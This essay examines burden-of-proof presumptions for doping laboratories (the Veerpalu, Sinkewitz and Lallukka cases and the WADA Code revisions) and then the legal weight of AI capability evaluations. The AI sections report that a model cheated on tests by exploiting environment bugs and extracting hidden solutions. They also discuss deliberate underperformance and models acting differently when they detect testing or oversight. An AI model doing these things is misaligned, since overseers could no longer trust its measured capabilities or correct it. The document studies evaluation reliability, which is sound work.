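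The laboratory measures the ratio with two kits that use different antibodies. Under WADA's 2010 guidelines, a man tested positive only if his ratio exceeded 1.81 on kit 1 and 1.68 on kit 2 in both samples, so a single reading below its kit's limit would clear him.

FIS argued that because the Cologne laboratory was accredited, the presumption covered everything, including the reliability of the test. The panel disagreed and applied the presumption only to how the laboratory had carried out the test. FIS had to prove a violation to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, and the panel held that this included proving that the method was scientifically sound.

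Veerpalu's challenges to the laboratory's conduct failed. He argued, for example, that the laboratory's accreditation no longer covered the test because the manufacturer had changed the coating on the tubes in the test kits. The panel saw no reason to think that the new coating had created a new method.

He lost on most of the science too. His experts, who again included de Boer, questioned whether the ratio was stable enough to use. The panel accepted that exercise could raise it somewhat, but not by enough to undermine the test. It found the method reliable, which left the decision limits in dispute.

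### How WADA set the limits

WADA wanted limits that only one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed, a specificity of 99.99 per cent. Observing such rare values directly would take tens of thousands of clean athletes. WADA's first study, in 2009, had 300, and many of their samples contained too little of the hormone to use. Men of African origin tended to have higher ratios than white men, so WADA analysed the two groups separately and adopted the higher limits. This favoured athletes, but the published limits then came from 45 men for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2.

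In a group that small, the chance that even one clean man exceeds the true 99.99 per cent point is less than 0.5 per cent. WADA therefore fitted a curve to the ratios it had and extended it to values it had probably never observed. The choice of curve matters a great deal at such extreme values. Suppose clean men have an average ratio of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the ratios follow a lognormal distribution, one man in 10,000 will exceed 1.94. If they follow a gamma distribution, which looks much the same in the middle, that threshold falls to 1.76. A man with a ratio of 1.85 would therefore test negative under the lognormal curve but positive under the gamma curve.

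The lognormal and gamma curves both fitted the data from the first study, and WADA chose the lognormal because it gave higher limits. It then ran two more studies to check the result. The first added only 38 usable samples from men for kit 2. The second had 352, but WADA completed it after Veerpalu had given his blood. The lognormal curve fitted neither new set of data well, so WADA switched to the gamma curve and concluded from it that the published limits were, if anything, too high.

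WADA had a reasonable case for switching from the lognormal to the gamma curve, since a badly fitting curve estimates extreme values poorly, and the panel accepted this. But the panel noted that the lognormal curve would apparently have produced significantly higher limits from the newer data, and it was not satisfied that the gamma curve was free of problems. It also reasoned that all three studies had sampled the same human population, whose true distribution should not change between studies.

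FIS's changing explanations further weakened its case. FIS and its experts first indicated that WADA had used the lognormal curve throughout. FIS corrected this only when it answered the panel's second set of written questions, months after the hearing. The panel did not think anyone had meant to mislead it. But FIS had offered no evidence that independent scientists had reviewed the calculations, and the panel observed that only FIS and WADA knew how WADA had done them.

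The panel also could not tell which samples WADA had left out or why. WADA had dropped seven samples from the last study, some because the results looked suspicious. Exclusions are difficult for anyone who sets a limit from athletes' samples, because leaving dopers in the reference group makes the limit too high, while removing everyone with an unusual ratio may exclude the clean athletes whose results would show that the limit is too low. The panel recommended that WADA document and explain every exclusion.

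### Why the panel cleared Veerpalu

Three of Veerpalu's readings were far above the limits. The fourth, from kit 2 on the B sample, was 2.00 against a limit of 1.68. The panel could not rule out that a properly calculated limit would make this reading negative. He needed only one negative reading, so the panel upheld his appeal, though it added that the existing limits were not necessarily wrong. The court said in a statement, reported in CTV News' *Olympic ski champion Andrus Veerpalu wins appeal on doping ban*, that many factors tended to indicate that he had used the hormone.

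The outcome follows from the burden of proof. WADA had claimed a precise error rate and held all the data that could support it, and Veerpalu could not have repeated the calculation. But the panel may not have asked the right question. It treated the limit as decisive, although the Code lets an organisation prove doping by any reliable means. The panel could have considered whether the four readings together showed that Veerpalu had used the hormone, whatever the exact limit.

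Owen reports in *Human growth hormone testing poised to resume* that anti-doping organisations stopped routine growth hormone testing for more than a year. Less than a year after the decision, another panel convicted Patrick Sinkewitz, a German cyclist who had tested positive under the same limits, although FasterSkier had thought the decision effectively made it impossible to prosecute anyone else under them.

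### Sinkewitz, Lallukka and the revised limits

Three athletes contested growth hormone results from 2011, with these ratios:

| | Kit 1 (A sample) | Kit 2 (A sample) | Kit 1 (B sample) | Kit 2 (B sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veerpalu | 2.62 | 3.07 | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| Sinkewitz | 2.45 | 2.43 | 3.16 | 2.34 |
| Lallukka | 3.74 | 2.82 | 3.44 | 2.65 |
| Limit for men, 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
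| Limit for men, 2014 | 1.81 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.87 |

The Sinkewitz panel held that the limits only told laboratories which results to report and did not define doping. It therefore asked the experts whether Sinkewitz's ratios showed synthetic hormone even without the limits. The German anti-doping agency's experts said the ratios clearly did. His own experts replied that there were too few data to exclude a false positive. The panel believed the agency's experts, partly because of their long experience with doping tests and the hormone.

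The panel distinguished Veerpalu's case as borderline, but it exaggerated how close he had been to the limit. As quoted in *WADA v. Juha Lallukka* by CAS (2014), it compared his reading of 2.00 with a limit of 1.81, which applied to the other kit. He was 0.32 above the correct limit, not 0.19. The distinction still holds, because even Sinkewitz's lowest reading was 0.66 above the limit.

WADA meanwhile asked statisticians at McGill University in Montreal and Descartes University in Paris to recalculate the limits. They used 21,943 results from routine testing between 2009 and 2013, including 5,092 kit 2 results from men. They excluded nine athletes who had admitted using the hormone or accepted a ban without contesting the result. They kept three men who were appealing against positive tests, however extreme their ratios. If any of the three had doped, including them would have raised the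 limits, in athletes' favour.

The limit for kit 1 stayed at 1.81 and the limit for kit 2 rose to 1.87. The rise supports the Veerpalu panel's doubts about kit 2, since it suggests that more than one clean man in 10,000 would have exceeded the old limit. But Veerpalu's lowest reading would still have been positive under the new limit. Even a study of 5,092 clean men has only about a 40 per cent chance of including anyone above the 99.99th percentile, so the statisticians still had to extrapolate, though from a far better estimate of the distribution.

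Juha Lallukka, a Finnish cross-country skier, was the first of the three to be judged against the new limits. Two Finnish bodies had cleared him, relying on the Veerpalu decision, and WADA appealed. CAS reversed the result in November 2014 and banned him for two years. The panel found that the new study resolved all three objections, because it used many more samples, explained its exclusions and had passed peer review. Lallukka complained that WADA was applying new limits to an old sample. The panel replied that limits were evidence, not rules, and that his ratios exceeded both the old and the new limits anyway.

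The panel heard only one side of the statistical argument in Lallukka's case, so its ruling is a weaker test of the new limits than WADA suggested. WADA told the press that the ruling "fully answers all the issues" from the earlier case, according to Associated Press' *WADA says HGH test validated by skier's ban* (2014). Lallukka filed no expert evidence and said he could not afford to support his criticisms. The court had granted him some legal aid, including the cost of experts for a hearing, but refused his request for more. He asked for a decision without a hearing and never commented on the final study, even after a reminder.

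The finding against Lallukka himself is more secure, because his ratios were so high that a modest error in the limits would not have mattered. According to WADA, his 3.74 was the highest kit 1 result any accredited laboratory had reported. WADA cited his kit 1 ratio of 1.86 in August 2012 to show how far it had fallen, but 1.86 is still above the limit. If he was clean by then, he had a natural ratio that WADA would expect in fewer than one man in 10,000. That would be a good reason to doubt a borderline result, but it would not explain a ratio twice as high.

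The panel noted that Lallukka had not explained the difference between the two dates. It also said that he had not proved the influence of outside factors, such as exercise or altitude, to its "comfortable satisfaction". That was the wrong standard, because an athlete has to prove facts only on the balance of probability. He had offered no evidence on the point, so he would have failed under either standard.

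### The presumption of scientific validity

In Lallukka's case WADA still had to prove that its limits were reliable, but it had already reversed that burden for later cases. WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* (2013), adopted that November and in force from January 2015, introduced a presumption that certain methods and decision limits are scientifically valid. WADA had begun consulting on the new Code in 2011, before the Veerpalu decision, but the presumption directly addresses the problem the decision had created.

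An athlete who wants to rebut the presumption must notify WADA of the challenge and its basis before a panel can properly consider it. Within ten days of receiving the notice and the case file, WADA has the right to join the case as a party, make submissions as a non-party or provide evidence in some other way. In cases before CAS, the panel must appoint a scientific expert to assist it if WADA asks for one.

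The 2015 version of the article protected methods and limits that WADA had approved after consulting scientists *and* that had been peer reviewed. In 2021, WADA replaced "and" with "or", so either is now enough. It also made clear that an athlete may dispute whether a method meets these conditions, and allowed lower hearing bodies, as well as CAS, to inform WADA of a challenge.

An athlete can now face two presumptions in the same case:

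| | Compliance (Article 3.2.2) | Scientific validity (Article 3.2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| What the panel presumes | The laboratory followed the Standard | The method or decision limit is sound |
| When it applies | WADA has accredited or approved the laboratory | WADA approved the method or limit after consulting scientists, or it has been through peer review |
| What the athlete must show | A departure that could reasonably have caused the finding | That the method or limit is not valid, or that the presumption does not apply to it |
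| Standard of proof | Balance of probability for the departure, and somewhat less for its possible effect | Balance of probability |
| Notice to WADA | Not needed | Needed before the challenge |
| If the athlete succeeds | The organisation must prove that the departure did not cause the finding | The article has no rule |

The gap in the last row probably matters little. Without the presumption, the organisation would still have to prove a violation, and a panel could require it to prove that the test is reliable, as the Veerpalu panel did.

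For certain substances, WADA tells laboratories not to report amounts below a minimum reporting level. WADA stated in a comment to the 2021 Code that athletes cannot contest where it sets these levels. Athletes also cannot argue in their defence that the true concentration might have been below the level, because the laboratory only has to estimate it. These restrictions are easier to justify than they would be for growth hormone, because a minimum reporting level spares some athletes who have a banned substance in their urine, whereas a limit for a natural hormone separates those who doped from those who did not.

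### Veerpalu's case under the later rules

The change from "and" to "or" could have changed the outcome of Veerpalu's case. Under the 2015 wording he would probably still have won, because FIS had no evidence that the calculation of the limits had been peer reviewed. The presumption would not have applied, and the burden of proof would have stayed with FIS.

Under the 2021 wording, the limits would be presumed valid if WADA had approved them after consulting the relevant scientists, and Veerpalu would have to prove them invalid. The result would depend on what "valid" means. If it means that the number is about right, he would probably lose, since the panel thought that new studies might well confirm the limits. If it means that adequate evidence supports the number, he would have a good case, because 48 men are too few to establish a rate of one in 10,000. The second meaning is better because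 a limit that happens to be right has not been scientifically established, and because it is easier for an athlete to show that the data are inadequate than to find the correct figure.

There are good reasons for some presumption of this kind. Without one, an organisation might have to prove the science behind a test again in every case, and different tribunals could reach different conclusions about the same limit, as the two Finnish bodies and the Sinkewitz panel roughly did within a year. WADA was also not a party to Veerpalu's appeal, so FIS had to defend calculations it had not made. The right to notice lets WADA defend its own work.

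But peer review was the part of the 2015 rule that required someone outside WADA to examine the evidence, and the 2021 wording lets WADA skip it. Consultation is a weaker check, because WADA chooses how to conduct it and the article does not require the scientists to agree. The presumption also gives WADA less reason to measure the error rates that Berry found missing.

### The records an athlete needs

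The laboratory's documentation package is useful mainly for challenging the laboratory. Veerpalu received his two days after asking for it. When he asked whether there was more, FIS replied that the package contained all the relevant documents. The laboratory did answer his written technical questions, and in doing so corrected a wrong ratio it had printed on one page.

Veerpalu could not tell from any of this how WADA had set the limits. FIS produced more documents after the CAS panel ordered it to, but the most damaging fact, that WADA had switched curves, emerged only through the panel's questions. FIS answered the second set of questions in December 2012, almost two years after Veerpalu gave his blood. A panel less willing to question the statistics would probably have missed the switch.

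The 2027 Standard still lets laboratories withhold validation studies for accredited methods, and Article 3.2.1 does not oblige WADA to release its data when an athlete notifies it of a challenge. The athlete therefore has to state the basis of the challenge before seeing the evidence most likely to support it, and then persuade the panel to order disclosure. A simple remedy would be for WADA to publish the data and calculations behind each limit, without athletes' names, when it adopts the limit.

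### Recent challenges to laboratories

Most athletes who contest a finding still dispute what happened to their own sample. The Indian runner Gomathi Marimuthu tested positive for a metabolite of nandrolone at four competitions in March and April 2019. She alleged departures from procedure in the collection, handling and analysis of her samples. World Athletics' disciplinary tribunal banned her for four years in May 2020 because, according to a summary of CAS 2020/A/7250, she had not explained exactly how these departures could have affected the results. Under the 2003 wording, she would not have needed to explain this. Positive tests at four competitions would also have made a chance laboratory error hard to believe.

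The American middle-distance runner Shelby Houlihan tested positive for the same metabolite in December 2020. The parties agreed to go straight to CAS, which banned her for four years in June 2021. Part of the dispute concerned how the laboratory interpreted the result, because eating offal from uncastrated pigs can also put the metabolite in urine. World Athletics argued that the laboratory had properly reported both samples, according to *Shelby Houlihan found guilty of an anti-doping rule violation*. In its summary of the award, CAS (2021) described interpretation as the laboratory's "prerogative", whether or not the athlete had suggested boar offal as the explanation.

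This makes a laboratory's judgement harder to challenge than its procedure. An athlete can use the rule and the record to prove that an analyst skipped a required step. But if the rules leave a decision to the laboratory's expertise, showing only that another expert would have decided differently does not prove a departure from the rules. The laboratory should still have to explain its reasons, because otherwise the athlete could not tell whether it had exercised any judgement.

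Houlihan could also try to show that she had not doped intentionally, and the evidence in her case included a hair analysis and a polygraph test. Showing a lack of intent can shorten a ban, but it does not remove the violation or call the laboratory's finding into question.

### What the 2027 Code changes

WADA kept the 2021 wording of the two presumptions, Articles 3.2.1 and 3.2.2, in the final text of the 2027 Code, so the burden of proof in a laboratory dispute shifts as it has since 2009. The official comment on Article 3.2.2 has one small correction. It now refers to the athlete meeting "these standards", in the plural, which fits the separate standards for the departure and its possible effect.

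WADA made several changes elsewhere in Article 3 and its comments:

- Panels may not treat lie-detector results as reliable analytical or scientific evidence.
- The burden and standard of proof now expressly cover athletes accused of breaking the terms of a ban, as well as those accused of doping.
- An athlete accused of missing tests may rely on a departure from the rules on how officials must try to find them, if it could reasonably have caused the missed test.
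- Calling a breach "fundamental" does not invalidate a finding unless the athlete shows that the breach could reasonably have caused it.

The comment on fundamental breaches matters most for disputed laboratory results. It targets the exception that helped the judoka Tong Wen, whose result a panel set aside because she had been denied the chance to attend the B analysis. The comment covers a breach of any international standard, so it would also stop a panel from annulling a result, as the Beijing panel did, merely because a laboratory's records were very bad.

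WADA had already limited the exception in the 2021 Code, which required an athlete who received no notice of the B sample's opening to show that the lack of notice could reasonably have caused the finding. The organisation could rebut this by showing that an independent witness had watched the opening and analysis and seen nothing irregular. The 2027 Code keeps this rule. An independent witness only partly replaces the athlete, because the witness can check a seal but may not know what the athlete would have looked for.

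WADA introduced the new comment with the words "for the avoidance of doubt", which suggests it regards the comment as a clarification, so an organisation might rely on it in a case that began before 2027. The International Olympic Committee made a similar argument about the 2009 wording in the Beijing case and lost, but it was trying to add a requirement that the earlier text did not contain. The argument would be stronger this time because the 2021 Code already contained the causation requirement for B sample notice.

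The exception may partly survive, because the Campbell-Brown panel based it on the organisation's overall burden of proof, which WADA has not changed. A panel could accept that a breach does not invalidate the finding and still decide that a finding obtained that way is not enough to convict. But it would need a reason to doubt the result itself, and could no longer rely only on the seriousness of the breach.

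## AI evaluators and the legal weight of their findings, 2024 to 2026

AI evaluators test what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone carry out a serious attack or cause harm by acting on its own. The results can change a developer's plans. For example, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development in August 2026, after the company's own tests put the model past its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. But no official body appears to accredit evaluators for this work, and the presumptions in current AI laws do not cover their findings.

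### How an evaluation is made

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. The test used a set of software tasks called Time Horizon 1.1 and an estimate of how long each task takes a skilled person. METR did not publish the tasks or the logs, which keeps developers from training models on the answers but makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

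The developer decides which versions of the model the evaluator gets. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer safeguards. This matters because a model may refuse a task it can do. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. For the earlier o3 model, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers had received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and release candidates.

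The evaluator then connects the model to a harness, the software that lets the model run commands and use other tools. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. METR used its own harness, and OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

METR reports the result as a 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains this as the human completion time of tasks that the model completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, which in simplified form is:

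chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 11.3 hours and we assume b is 1, the model would complete 92 per cent of one-hour tasks and 22 per cent of 40-hour tasks.

Scoring was the main difficulty in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, and METR detected more cheating than in any other publicly tested model. The time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

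Suppose a model attempts ten 40-hour tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the evaluator excludes the four cheating attempts. The model's time horizon is therefore below, above or exactly 40 hours, depending on a choice the evaluator makes after the runs are over.

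Counting cheating as failure is probably the best choice for measuring software skill, since an answer obtained by cheating does not show that the model could have done the work. But it may underestimate a model that cheated on tasks it could have completed honestly. And in a test of whether a model could break into a computer system, finding a bug in the test is some evidence that it could.

Tabbit (2026), a website that summarises model tests, gives METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the lower figure as 5 to 40 hours. It also lists a third METR estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Both intervals include the range from 13 to 40 hours, so neither estimate could show with much confidence whether the model was above or below a threshold in that range. METR did not consider any of its figures reliable.

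### Judging a result against a threshold

Developers make most threshold judgments themselves, sometimes by comparing a new model with an older one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This comparison saves work, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the second.

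Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models shows how difficult a close case can be. The public version said AI had accelerated the company's own research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports more uncertainty in the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

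In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

We cannot tell from a figure of 1.97 whether the true value is above or below 2 unless the uncertainty is extremely small. Doping laboratories allow for such uncertainty in the athlete's favour. An early warning threshold is meant to prompt precautions before a danger is certain, so there is a good case for making the allowance in the other direction and counting a result just below 2 as a crossing. Anthropic's public wording did not indicate how close the figure was to 2.

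METR had also reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion from that report alone, but accepted it because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

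### Who evaluates, and on what terms

METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. METR acknowledges that the companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Government institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also run tests. Almost all of this work on unreleased models depends on the developer's consent.

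Developers have often controlled what evaluators may publish. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered part of its August report. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers of a published review cannot know how many other reviews a developer has blocked.

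The terms improved in the autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The six team members use company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

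In METR's November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material affected the conclusions. That right to disclose is a useful protection against a misleading report, but it doesn't let an outsider repeat the reasoning. Brinsa complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence.

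OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access, but the agreements are narrower.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff may examine a handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to give them further access. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will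 receive the full findings.

Transluce may therefore find a serious problem in an unreleased model and be unable to tell the public. The board committee could act on the problem, though that committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI. Transluce will at least publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive or work against their developers. It announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

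Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She criticised the rule that employees need OpenAI's approval before they can speak freely to Apollo, and the lack of access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

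By 4 December Apollo was also complaining that OpenAI had limited its work. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo considers this scope too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. If it reports no sign of models working against their developers, that result will be little evidence about the training it could not examine.

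### Whether anyone accredits evaluators

OpenAI was nearly right when it told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for an evaluator's work, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. AEF-1 helps readers judge how much freedom an evaluator had, but it does not certify the quality of the evaluator's tests.

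The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the firms that audit organisations against it. An auditor can therefore be accredited to check whether a developer has a process for assessing risk, which is quite different from measuring whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

An evaluator could in principle seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, as doping laboratories do. But the accreditor would need a stable method to assess, and AI tests change quickly. METR's 2026 task revision removed flawed tasks and added longer ones, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The accreditor would also need test cases with known answers, like WADA's blind samples, but nobody knows a new frontier model's true capabilities in advance. A workable substitute might be a model that researchers have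 trained to hide a particular ability. The evaluator would be scored on whether it found that ability.

The American and British institutes test models and write guidance, but neither licenses private evaluators. The British government's 2025 plan for AI assurance began with a code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance professionals. In Europe, developers who sign the July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models commit to using qualified independent evaluators in many cases. The code describes the expertise these evaluators should have but lets developers choose them.

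California has considered going further. Senate Bill 813, which Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Under similar proposals, a state would license several "independent verification organisations", which would compete for developers' business while the state checked their results. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient one. Supporters answer that the state could withdraw a licence, but this would work only if the state could discover for itself that a certificate was wrong.

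### Presumptions in AI law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains several presumptions. Some depend on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. The main American examples come from the states.

| Rule | What the law presumes | Who benefits | How to rebut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 40 | A system or model that meets a harmonised standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers | The developer | An authority shows that the product breaks the requirements or that the standard is inadequate |
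| EU AI Act, Article 32 | An assessment body that meets a harmonised standard also meets the Act's requirements for such bodies | The assessment body | An authority investigates and finds that the body does not qualify |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | A model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations has high-impact capabilities | The regulator | The developer shows that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk |
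| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | A person used reasonable care | The developer or user of the AI system | The state's attorney general proves otherwise |

The presumption of conformity in Article 40 of the EU AI Act has no effect until the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original April 2025 deadline for writing the standards, and the EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models can use the code of practice to help show that they comply, but following it does not give them the presumption.

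Article 32 of the EU AI Act looks most like the rule for doping laboratories, because it creates a presumption in favour of a body that tests other people's products. That presumption covers only the body's general fitness and, unlike WADA's, does not extend to whether the body tested a particular system properly. Assessment bodies also have a limited role, since developers of most high-risk systems may assess their own products and the Act does not use these bodies to test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities.

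Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has a capability based on the amount of computing used to train it, without testing the model. The burden is on the developer to persuade the Commission otherwise. A good evaluation would be natural evidence, but the Commission would have to decide for itself how far to believe the evaluator.

Since August 2026, Article 92 has also allowed the Commission to test a model itself, either because the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance or because the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The article creates no presumption that the experts' findings are correct. If the Commission fines a developer based on their work, the developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

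Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives a defence to some defendants who discover a violation through their own testing or who follow a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the American standards agency. Neither route requires an outside evaluator.

The early version of SB 813 would have given evaluators' work more weight by letting a developer use a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. California did not enact that version. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but gives the evaluators' conclusions no special status.

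Some supporters of licensed verifiers prefer a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care. This might change less than it seems to, because in an ordinary negligence case the injured person already has to prove that the defendant was careless. The presumption would matter mainly if courts demanded stronger proof to overcome it, or if juries treated the certificate as nearly conclusive. The injured person would also have trouble rebutting it, because the developer and the verifier would hold the evidence about the test. Athletes have the same problem with laboratory files, but they are at least parties to the test and can ask for a second analysis.

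### How reliable the results are

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures are clear recent evidence that the scoring method can matter more than the measurement. The higher figure is at least 24 times the lower. Under METR's older estimate that time horizons double every seven months, a 24-fold gap represents about 32 months of progress. To its credit, METR itself disclosed the problem, when a less careful evaluator might have published a single number.

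The result also depends on how much effort the evaluator puts into testing. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had relatively little time to test o3 in 2025 and expected that more work on drawing out the model's abilities would have raised its scores. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluator failed to draw it out. If the evaluator has ruled out cheating, a finding that a model is below a threshold is harder to trust than a finding that it is above.

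A model may also perform badly on purpose. METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this. METR added in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to a checklist had increased its confidence in the results. Using those answers was sensible, since only OpenAI knew some of the facts, but it means that the outside evaluator's finding rested partly on the developer's word.

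Apollo and OpenAI have jointly shown that models behave differently when they detect evaluation or oversight. Doping laboratories don't face this problem, because a urine sample doesn't change in response to being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, repeating the test will give the same favourable result, and so will similar scenarios run by another evaluator. Records of how the model behaves in ordinary use are better evidence, which is a strong reason to give evaluators access to them.

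Evaluators have seldom repeated one another's tests closely enough to measure an error rate. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". The exchange helped find problems that one team had missed. But when two teams choose different scenarios, a disagreement could come from the model, the scenarios or the scoring. OpenAI has encouraged such differences by asking outside teams to apply their own methods.

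Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access. A fairly cheap start would be for two evaluators to run the same tasks on the same saved version of a model, using the same harness and scoring rules, agreed in advance. Comparing their results would show how much of the variation comes from the evaluators themselves, but it would not reveal a flaw in the tasks, because both evaluators would be using the same ones.

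## How much deference an accredited AI evaluator's finding should receive

WADA's rule for laboratories is a presumption about the tester. A law can also presume something about the thing tested, for example that an AI model is safe until somebody shows otherwise. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, discuss this second kind of presumption by treating an audit as a statistical test. Such a test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the auditor keeps unless the evidence against it is strong enough. A developer gains by disclosing as little as possible if the auditor assumes that its system complies with the law, but has a reason to disclose more if the auditor assumes the opposite. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but Cen and Alur point out that its law does not specify which assumption to make.

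*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) comes closer to WADA's rule. It proposes "deference to audit" for courts that review government agencies' use of AI. A court would defer to an agency that had shown how it checked and documented its system, but not to one that merely claimed expertise. An evaluator could earn deference in the same way. Applying this idea and the two versions of WADA's burden shift to contested AI evaluations is an extrapolation from these works.

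### A strong presumption

Under a strong presumption, a tribunal would accept an accredited evaluator's finding unless the developer proved that a serious breach had produced it. The best reason for this rule is that disputes have to end. A large AI developer could afford many cases as long and expensive as Landis's, while a small nonprofit evaluator could spend most of its time defending old results. By the time a tribunal ruled, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

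Regulators also need findings they can act on. If every score is open to full argument, the developer with the most expert witnesses may get the mildest restrictions. Mistakes also usually do less harm than in sport. An athlete wrongly reported as positive can lose a career, whereas a model wrongly placed above a threshold gets safeguards it did not need or reaches customers late.

But the strength of such a presumption should depend on how rigorous the accreditation is. WADA sends a candidate laboratory at least 40 blind samples before accrediting it. AI evaluators have no equivalent test, so a strong presumption would give them credit for checks that nobody has made. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for regulating frontier AI, concluded that most of the necessary measurement methods, threshold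 definitions and assessor institutions did not yet exist. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, no institution has evaluated frontier models at scale.

Another, more direct way to deal with delay would be to keep restrictions in force until the tribunal rules. A developer would then gain little by dragging out the case, and the tribunal could still examine the evidence properly.

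### A presumption earned by conditions

An evaluator could instead have to meet conditions before it receives the presumption. The most useful seem to be a written standard, retained raw data, an independent repeat and published error rates.

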